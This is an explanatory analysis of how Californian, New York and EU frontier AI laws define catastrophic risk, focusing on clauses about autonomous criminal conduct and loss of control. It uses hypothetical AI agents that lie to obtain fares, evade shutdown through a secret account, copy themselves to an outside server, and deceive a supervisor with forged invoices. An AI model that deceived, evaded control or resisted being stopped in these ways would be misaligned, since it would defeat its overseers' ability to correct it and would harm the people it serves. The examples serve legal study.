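# Autonomous conduct and loss of control in the catastrophe definitions of frontier AI law

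## What is a catastrophe definition, and where does loss of control appear in it?

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These rules require developers to look for certain dangers in their models, publish how they deal with them and report serious incidents to the authorities. The catastrophe definition is the passage in each text that specifies which dangers count. Legislators in California and New York first called these dangers "critical harm" and later "catastrophic risk", while the EU uses the term "systemic risk".

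All the definitions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also cover, in some form, harm from a model that acts without human oversight or escapes its developer's control. Lawyers have dealt with weapons for much longer than with a machine's own conduct, which drafters worded differently in almost every definition.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

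Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of a model that does what they want. For example, a scammer has a chatbot write a message in the style of a bank, and a pensioner hands over her savings.

A model is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, a traveller might ask an AI assistant for the cheapest flight home, and the assistant might invent a death in the family to get a bereavement fare, though she never asked it to lie.

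Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a model. For example, the same traveller discovers the lie, tells the assistant to stop and cuts off its access to her account. The assistant keeps making bookings through a second account that it opened some days earlier and that she doesn't know about.

These categories overlap, but each can occur without the others. A misaligned model may be easy to switch off. A thief who runs a stolen copy of a model has taken it out of the developer's control, even though the model itself did nothing unusual. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a page from an AI safety research organisation, points out that policymakers lack a shared understanding of "loss of control", although the phrase appears in Californian law, the EU Code and company policies.

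### The four texts and their status

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024, came first. It would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), he objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and thought small models could be just as dangerous. The bill is still worth reading because the later American texts share much of its structure and some of its phrases.

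Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its main provisions have applied since 1 January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. The Act covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

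In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for further AI safety measures. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists safety standards set by the state rather than the companies, independent testing, a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that these are proposals for legislation, so they do not change the text of SB 53. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to advise, by January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not require advice on the definition of "catastrophic risk".

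New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, exists in two versions. The legislature passed the original in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers that would be made by a later amendment. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, whose catastrophe definition follows SB 53's almost word for word.

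The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is one way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, which is the binding law. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call it a "voluntary tool" in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk obligations. Companies still have good reason to sign. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will treat adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance with the Act, while companies that don't sign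 must prove compliance by other means. Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

Federal law can displace state law, which American lawyers call preemption, and the Trump administration has pushed for preemption of state AI laws since December 2025. An executive order that month directed a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these is a statute. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

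The state definitions stand for now, but they could be affected by the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover much the same matters. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

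### The parts of a catastrophe definition

The American definitions all contain a harm threshold, a causal link between the harm and the model, and a list of the kinds of conduct that count. Most also contain exclusions. The EU text has looser counterparts to some of these elements.

A harm threshold is the number of casualties or the amount of damage that a harm must reach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set it at "mass casualties", without giving a number, or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million of damage. The weapons clause had no monetary alternative, so a radiological device that ruined a port but killed nobody would have qualified only under the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The RAISE Act as passed, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), set the threshold at death or serious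 injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Under both, the harm must come from a single incident, so smaller losses from separate incidents do not add up to a catastrophe. The EU definition contains no figure.

The two American terms also differ in kind. A critical harm is an event, and the duties in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act concerned an "unreasonable risk" of that event. SB 53 instead defines a catastrophic risk, and includes the words "foreseeable and material" in the definition.

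The causal link keeps developers from being held responsible for every disaster in which someone happened to use a chatbot. Under SB 1047, a model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. New York's legislators kept that phrase in 2025 and added a rule for harm inflicted by a person, which counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 53 uses a shorter test, later copied by New York, under which the developer's work with the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. EU law instead requires a systemic risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

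The next part of a definition is its list of conduct. The weapons clauses in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act concerned the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. SB 53 focuses instead on the model's contribution, which it describes as "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon, but it does not define that phrase. The EU wording is the broadest. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and every stage from the design of a weapon or material to its use, whether the model makes those stages easier for malicious people or makes the result worse.

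These texts classify cyberattacks in different ways. SB 1047 had a separate clause for attacks on critical infrastructure, whether a model carried them out itself or made them possible through precise instructions. The original RAISE Act had no clause on cyberattacks. SB 53 includes them in its autonomous-conduct clause, which covers a model acting with little or no human oversight in ways that would be a crime if a human did the same. The EU Code lists large-scale cyber offence as a separate risk, alongside harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

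The table gives each definition's wording, shortened where the original is long. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a row because their definitions match.

| Text | Harm threshold | Weapons clause | Autonomous-conduct clause | Evasion or loss-of-control clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million of damage (casualties only, for weapons) | "Creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | Model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", causes death, great bodily injury or property damage or loss, and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence for a human | None |
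| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025, since replaced) | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | "Creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | Model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence for a human | None |
| SB 53 (in force) and amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon | Conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft for a human | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
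| EU Code (2025, voluntary) | No figure; "significant impact on the Union market" that can spread at scale | "Enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents" | None | "Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |

Exclusions narrow the list, and the best known concerns public information. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a model that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have caused a critical harm as the bill defined it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have a similar exclusion for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the statutory term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot invoke the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

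All three of these texts also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also exempt lawful activity of the federal government. The original RAISE Act had no list of exclusions and relied on its rule about human intervention. The EU Code has no such list either, but its requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities excludes some of the same harms.

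The place of loss of control has shifted from text to text. In SB 1047 it has no clause of its own within "critical harm"; the "escape" of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, appears only among the incidents that a developer would have had to report. The original RAISE Act mentions a model that might "evade the control" of its developer or user, but as something to test for, outside the definition of critical harm. SB 53 moved evasion of control into the catastrophe definition. It also uses the words "loss of control", without defining them, in the legislature's findings and in the list of reportable incidents. Only the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU chapter on these risks, has an entry under that name with a description.

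### Why so much hangs on the definition

The catastrophe definition determines what a company's duties under these texts cover. Under SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The company must describe how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic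 risk.

Incident reporting depends only partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and model deception that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It also includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, whether or not the harm meets the definition's threshold.

The other texts work in a similar way. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the original RAISE Act contained a comparable ban. Signatories of the EU Code must assess four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) for every model in its scope and look for other systemic risks.

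In California, developers interpret the definition before any official does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as an approach in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check their claims. A developer's staff must therefore decide what counts as expert-level help with a weapon, or as evasion of control. If they conclude that a danger falls outside the definition, SB 53 does not require them to include it in the framework.

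## How did SB 1047 bring in crimes committed by a model?

SB 1047 included a clause on crimes that a model commits by itself when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. On a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's sponsors called this danger "autonomously executed criminal activity". They conceded that no model could yet do such damage, but thought that models trained in the next couple of years might.

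Drafters reworded the clause at least three times before the legislature passed the bill in August. The table shows the changes in wording. Every version referred to California's Penal Code, which defines murder, theft and most other well-known crimes.

| Version | Independence of the model | Crime | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2024 | "Autonomously" | Anything that "would violate the Penal Code" | Not mentioned | At least $500 million of damage |
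| 5 June | "Autonomously" | Anything that "would violate the Penal Code" | "With the necessary mental state" | At least $500 million of damage, with "bodily harm to another human" or "the theft of, or harm to, property" |
| Committee text, 18 June | "Autonomously" | "A serious or violent felony" | "With the requisite mental state" | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million of damage |
| Final text, August | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A Penal Code crime, or soliciting or aiding one | The crime must be one "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million of damage, with "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss" |

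### The February wording

The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered damage by a model that "autonomously" did something that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". The clause was unchanged in the print of 16 April, after three rounds of amendments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, paraphrased it as conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human".

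Under the February clause, any Penal Code offence qualified, however minor, if the damage was large enough. The clause would have covered a model that ran a company's payments and used forged transfers to move $600 million out of customers' accounts. It might not have covered a model that killed two hundred people but destroyed little of value, because it measured harm only in dollars.

The clause fit poorly into the bill's definition of "hazardous capabilities". At the time, the term meant a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. Both phrases fit a person using a model as a tool, but not a model acting on its own, since nobody is using it.

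The rules on training and release had a similar mismatch. Developers could not train a model if "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The ban on release mentioned only an individual. Read literally, the release ban did not cover a model whose only danger was its own conduct, although developers also had a general duty to manage such risks.

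### The missing state of mind

Most crimes consist of an act and a state of mind. A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase from an airport carousel does what a thief does, but she commits no theft because she doesn't intend to steal. Under Section 20 of California's Penal Code, every crime requires intent or criminal negligence as well as an act.

SB 1047 classified a model's act as if a human had done it. The drafters took this approach because a model has no state of mind in law, so a clause on "crimes committed by a model" would, read strictly, have covered nothing. The approach avoided the dispute over whether software can intend anything. It also let developers and courts use existing definitions, since judges have long been deciding what counts as theft or arson.

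SB 1047 used the comparison to a crime only to describe the harm. It did not make the model or its developer criminally liable, and the state could enforce the bill only through civil lawsuits. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version, confirms that the bill had no criminal penalties.

But the February text did not specify the imaginary human's state of mind. Suppose a model controls the ventilation in a chemical warehouse beside a port. It cuts the fans to save electricity, fumes build up, and an explosion does $700 million of damage. A person who cut the fans to burn the warehouse down would be guilty of arson, but one who did the same thing through an honest and understandable mistake would not be guilty of any crime.

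By 5 June the drafters had filled the gap by specifying that the imagined human acted "with the necessary mental state". The explosion now counted, but the clause became very wide, because almost any destructive accident would be a crime if somebody had caused it on purpose. The same version also narrowed the clause by requiring bodily harm, theft or harm to property. A model that bribed officials would no longer have been covered unless somebody was hurt or lost property as a result.

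### What the Assembly committee changed in June

The next changes appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June that compares the committee's proposed amendments with the older wording. The committee limited the clause to conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony". California has statutory lists of such felonies, which it uses mainly to sentence repeat offenders. The lists include murder, arson and kidnapping, but not ordinary fraud, embezzlement or most computer crimes. The clause would therefore no longer have covered the payments model's forged transfers, even at $600 million.

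The analysis explains this change only with a general remark that the committee was clarifying the bill's scope. One plausible reason is that the felony lists offset the breadth of the "mental state" wording. That wording has the reader imagine every act as deliberate, and the lists limit those acts to serious ones.

The committee also added "mass casualties" as an alternative to the dollar figure, so the definition covered models that kill many people but cause little property damage.

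The committee's reasons for another amendment are on record. Under the February definition, a harm counted only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee's staff pointed out that "an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree" might escape the bill, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors replied that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the comparison with an exclusion for public information, so that the bill covered the robot example.

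This was probably the most important June change for the autonomous-conduct clause. Testing whether a harm would be harder to cause without the model makes sense for a nerve agent recipe, where the model contributes knowledge. But most crimes are easy to commit without AI, so the test would have excluded much of what a model might do itself with a robot or access to a bank account.

The committee also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and based the whole bill on harms that a model might "cause or enable". The ban on release now applied wherever there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm", with no mention of an individual. The committee rewrote the ban because it feared that the old verb, "refrain", obliged developers only to try to comply, but the new wording also extended the ban to models that are dangerous without anybody misusing them.

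### The final text

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four more versions of the bill after the hearing, dated 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. During this period, drafters removed the felony lists and wrote the final clause.

It is harder to find out who asked for the final wording of the autonomous-conduct clause. Anthropic had signalled in a letter of 23 July that it could support an amended bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), and an article by Crouse (2024) is headlined *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote the sponsors' own account, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He goes through the August changes one by one, including the new requirement that a model "materially" enable a harm. He lists no change to the autonomous-conduct clause, so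 there is no good reason to credit Anthropic with its final wording.

The California Legislature's final text replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is easier to meet. For example, the operator of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through other software) may look at its log once a day. A lawyer could argue that the agent does not act autonomously, but its supervision is clearly limited.

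The final text also brought back most of the crimes that the committee had removed. Any Penal Code crime qualified if it required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so the forged transfers counted again, but offences that required no guilty state of mind were still excluded.

SB 1047 also left out crimes in California codes other than the Penal Code, such as securities fraud, which is in the Corporations Code. A trading model that crashed a market by placing fake orders might have caused billions of dollars in losses without doing anything that the Penal Code specifies as a crime.

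The drafters added "solicitation or aiding and abetting", which covered a model that talks a person into a crime or helps with one. This brought the clause much closer to covering ordinary misuse. A chatbot answers millions of questions that no employee reads, so its developer supervises it only loosely, and some of its answers will help criminals.

### Whose state of mind, and how much oversight?

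The final text omitted the earlier words "with the requisite mental state". The conduct had to be something that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This wording can be read in two ways, depending on how the reader imagines the human.

On a broad reading, the requirement concerns only the type of crime. Arson is a crime that requires intent, whoever is accused of it. The reader assumes the intent, as in June, so the warehouse explosion counts. On a narrow reading, the hypothetical human has the same information as the model and shows the same signs of purpose. If the model's records show only a misread sensor, the human made an honest mistake and committed no crime. If they show that the model switched off an alarm so that staff would not notice the fumes, the human appears at least reckless.

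The broad reading is easier to apply, but under it the criminal-law test would exclude almost nothing, since most serious damage would be a crime if done on purpose. The narrow reading would let the test exclude some cases, but it brings back the question of what a model "knew" or was "trying" to do, which the imaginary human was supposed to avoid. The deletion of the June phrase is some evidence for the narrow reading. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ever had to choose between the two.

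The difficulty is worst for aiding and abetting. In California, a person who helps a criminal is an accomplice only if he knows of the criminal's purpose and means to further it. Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how a certain alarm works. A locksmith who gave the same answer would be guilty if he was in on the plan, but not if he was just answering a stranger's question. The chatbot's words could be identical in both cases, so whether it seems guilty depends on which locksmith the reader compares it to.

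Neither reading concerns the developer's own state of mind. The bill dealt with the developer's fault separately, through its rules on reasonable care and unreasonable risk.

The oversight test was also uncertain, because the bill did not define "limited". One employee might approve hundreds of an agent's actions an hour without reading them, while another might watch everything an agent does but be unable to stop it in time. The word "or" in "oversight, intervention, or supervision" suggests that only one of the three had to be limited, in which case both agents would have met the test. On that reading, the clause would have covered most useful agents, since people use agents largely to avoid watching every step.

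The test also did not depend on whether anybody wanted the crime. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to empty pensioners' accounts and leaves it to work with limited supervision. The agent follows his instructions, and its conduct would be theft if a human did it. The clause covered this misuse as well as a misaligned model that starts stealing unprompted. It therefore directed developers to consider crimes by loosely supervised models, but not specifically whether a model might act against its instructions.

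The clause also had no rule for adding up losses. If one model committed ten thousand thefts of $50,000 each, the total would be $500 million, but it was unclear from the text whether this counted as one harm or ten thousand smaller ones.

### The cyberattack clause

The February version of SB 1047 had a separate clause on critical infrastructure, which covered damage "through cyberattacks" without specifying the model's part in them. The final version covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack or a series of attacks. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* mentions only the instructions, but the text the legislature passed also included attacks by the model itself.

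The clause covered both misuse and autonomous conduct. A hacker following a model's plan to shut down a water utility and a model shutting it down by itself would have counted as the same critical harm if the result was mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The clause did not depend on whether the conduct would be a crime if a human committed it, or on how much oversight the model had. A model that attacked a power station under its operator's constant supervision would therefore have been covered, even if it fell outside the clause on autonomous conduct.

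The requirement of "precise instructions" excluded less specific help. A model that explained in general terms how industrial control systems work would not have met it, and a model that wrote a convincing email to trick an engineer into revealing a password probably would not have either. Working attack code is a harder case, because a program is a set of precise instructions to a computer, but the drafters may have meant instructions to a person.

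The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a "debilitating effect" on security, public health or safety "in the state". An attack on the Texas power grid would probably not have counted, because its effects would be felt outside California. The bill also left "cyberattack" undefined, so it is unclear whether the term would cover an accident in which a model that a utility was using to test its defences brought down the whole network.

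### Harms "of comparable severity"

The last item on the list was a catch-all, which in February covered "other threats to public safety and security" as severe as the listed harms. By 5 June the drafters had changed "threats" to "grave threats", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then changed that to "grave harms", the wording in the final text.

The catch-all is the only part of the definition that could have covered loss of control without a crime. Suppose a hospital chain tells a model to build up stocks of a scarce drug. The model buys nearly all the supply in the state, ignores staff who tell it to stop, and hundreds of patients elsewhere die. Buying a drug wholesale is ordinarily lawful, whatever the buyer intends, so the autonomous-conduct clause does not apply even on its broad reading.

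A developer would have had two decent arguments that the catch-all did not apply here. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind, and everything else on this list was a weapon, an attack or a crime. Also, if the catch-all covered lawful conduct, restricting the previous clause to crimes would have been pointless. But the text required comparable *severity* and did not mention a comparable kind, and hundreds of deaths are as severe as the harms on the list. The more natural reading is that comparable severity was enough, so the drug case would probably have counted.

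Under SB 1047's final wording, a model's escape was not in itself a critical harm. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server, where its developer can't switch it off, and then does nothing. Under the February wording, a lawyer could have called this a threat to public safety. The final wording required a grave harm, and the model has so far harmed no one. Loss of control still mattered as a possible cause of disaster, so a developer who saw a real chance that an escaped model would go on to kill people had to take that risk into account.

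The legislators had heard about the risk of losing control of AI. The committee's analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", and staff described the amended bill as a strong framework for oversight given that danger. But the bill's findings mention only weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons as examples of new threats.

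### Objections to the clause

The February wording looked alarmingly broad, since the Penal Code includes many petty offences. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* defended it on the grounds that a bill with a $500 million harm threshold was not concerned with everyday phishing attacks or scams. This is a good answer for a single small crime, but a weaker one for a model that commits small crimes in huge numbers, because the clause had no rule on adding up their harm.

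The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since developers could not foresee every use of their models. This is a serious objection in the case of the fraudster on holiday. Calvin replied that the developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the wrongdoer, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that judges would often ask whether the fraudster could have caused the harm anyway. But the Chamber's argument is weak where a model commits a crime that nobody asked for, because no user intended harm and the developer is usually better placed than anyone else to have prevented it.

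The Chamber also complained that developers had to decide whether a model lacked hazardous capabilities before they had trained it. This was especially difficult for autonomous conduct, because a company cannot observe how a model behaves unsupervised until it has trained the model. The committee agreed that the procedure was confusing and removed the exemption that depended on it. Developers would instead assess a finished model before using or releasing it.

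The catch-all raised a different worry, that a future official might stretch "grave harms" to cover political misinformation or other speech they disliked. That case would have been hard to win in court, because the harms had to be comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But a company deciding in advance what to test for would still have been uncertain.

Most of the public argument was about other parts of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists disputes over how much confidence in safety the bill demanded, the meaning of perjury, the "kill switch" and which developers the bill covered, but does not list crimes committed by a model.

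The law scholar Gabriel Weil, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), called the bill an important first step that fell short of protecting the public. He argued that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, which means a victim need not prove that the developer was careless. The owners of the ruined port could then claim compensation for the warehouse explosion without anyone having to imagine a human arsonist in the model's place. A defender of SB 1047 could answer that compensation comes after the explosion, whereas the bill required developers to look for dangers beforehand and so had to describe what to look for.

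## How did New York and SB 53 rewrite the clause on autonomous conduct?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with an autonomous-conduct clause close to SB 1047's. In California, Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, contained a different version of the clause in July and a narrower one by September, when the legislature passed the bill. New York then replaced its wording with California's.

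The final version of the clause excluded a model's conduct at a lower level of human involvement than before. It covered only four crimes, down from most of a penal code, and appeared to cover a cyberattack only if the model carried it out unattended.

### New York's version of June 2025

The test for crimes in the RAISE Act as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), including the words on soliciting and aiding, comes almost unchanged from SB 1047, but refers to New York's Penal Law instead of California's Penal Code. The office of the bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called the danger "automated criminal activity" in a press release on the New York State Senate website.

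New York's Penal Law contains hundreds of offences, including arson, forgery, larceny (theft) and computer tampering. An unattended agent that wiped a bank's records could therefore have caused a critical harm, even though the Act had no clause on cyberattacks.

The borrowed phrase "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" did not quite fit New York law, because the Penal Law recognises four guilty states of mind (intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence) and gross negligence is not one of them. A court would probably have treated gross negligence as criminal negligence, which in New York means a gross departure from reasonable care.

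New York's legislators made a larger change to the test of human involvement. SB 1047's test was "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the RAISE Act's was "no meaningful human intervention". The two phrases can lead to different results, as the cases below show. A month later, *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described the RAISE Act's test as "limited human intervention", possibly from an earlier print of the bill.

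### SB 53 in July 2025

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it stood that month. Wiener's draft defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four things, and a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or huge losses from an incident "involving a dangerous capability".

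There were four dangerous capabilities. Two were helping with a CBRN weapon and evading control. The third was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement. The fourth was to engage in conduct, "with limited human intervention", that would be extortion, theft or "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it.

The phrase "serious or violent felony" had appeared in the committee's June 2024 amendments to SB 1047, where it excluded ordinary theft and fraud. The July draft avoided that gap by also naming extortion and theft. It covered fewer crimes than New York's version, but its test of human involvement was easier to meet.

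One of the two reasons the committee's staff gave for the list was that before frontier models each of these capabilities "would have required expert-level knowledge". This followed the advice of Newsom's expert working group, which had told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older technology such as search engines already made possible. The reasoning fits nerve agents and malware, but it fits theft and extortion poorly because people with no expertise have always managed both. The committee had run into the same problem a year earlier with the robot that goes on a stabbing spree.

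The staff's other reason is better. A model can operate with "minimal or no human prompting", so unlike a search engine, it can commit a crime itself. This difference would justify the clause even for crimes that need no skill.

The July draft also allowed losses to be added together if they came from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", a rule SB 1047 lacked. If an agent had taken $50,000 from each of 30,000 accounts over a month, the state could have treated the thefts as one scheme that stole $1.5 billion.

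### The enacted clause and New York's copy

Wiener's final version dropped the term "dangerous capability" and put the list in the definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the autonomous-conduct clause covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense".

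A second staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 11 September, lists how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One entry is "narrowing and refining various definitions", including the merger of dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk. The list does not mention the new place of cyberattacks or the stricter test of human involvement. It therefore does not establish that these changes were also concessions to the bill's opponents, though that is a reasonable inference.

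Legislators also deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the final version, so the harm must arise from "a single incident". The state could still argue that a month of thefts by one agent is a single incident. A developer would answer that the deleted words covered exactly this case, and would have the stronger argument.

The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same clause as SB 53, including the punctuation in the list of crimes, and no longer refers to the Penal Law. It also keeps California's terms, such as "theft by false pretense", a Californian expression for conduct that New York prosecutes as larceny. A New York court would almost certainly read "theft" as larceny, but "assault" is harder to interpret because the two states define that crime differently.

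### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

Suppose an employee reviews a sample of an agent's payments every Friday and occasionally reverses one. Her oversight is limited, so SB 1047 would have applied to a theft that the agent committed between reviews. But she does catch mistakes, so her oversight is also meaningful in the ordinary sense, and a developer could argue that SB 53 does not cover the same theft.

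The new wording also changed the effect of the word "or". Under SB 1047, conduct probably fell within the clause if any one of oversight, intervention or supervision was limited. In SB 53, "no" applies to every item in the list, so a single meaningful form of human involvement is enough to take the conduct out of the clause.

This makes SB 53 narrower than the original RAISE Act, which mentioned only intervention. If a worker watches an agent and doesn't press the button that would stop it, he has not intervened, so the original RAISE Act would have applied. But he may well have provided oversight, in which case SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would not apply.

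None of these texts defines "meaningful". It is better to judge oversight by whether the person had enough information, time and power to stop the agent than by the result. If the result decided the question, a person who let an agent steal a billion dollars could not have exercised meaningful oversight. Every catastrophe would then count as lacking meaningful oversight, and the condition would add almost nothing to the definition. Developers can also apply the first test in advance, as they must when they assess a risk. Under that test, an employee who approves hundreds of actions an hour without reading them does not provide meaningful oversight, because she has no time to judge any of them.

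The clause is harder to apply when an agent deceives its supervisor. Suppose the agent shows her forged invoices, and she studies them carefully and approves the payments. She had the time and power to refuse, but her information was false. The list of crimes offers some help because it includes theft by false pretense, which means deceiving an owner into handing over property. If approval won by deception counted as meaningful oversight, an agent that robbed its operator this way would fall outside the clause because the deception worked. It makes more sense to treat the supervisor's approval as no meaningful check.

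The stricter test matters less for crimes such as theft than for dangers that come mainly from people who work closely with the model, as many hackers do. A frontier developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses, and some of them will leave it unattended, so theft remains a foreseeable risk even if other businesses supervise the model carefully.

### From a penal code to four crimes

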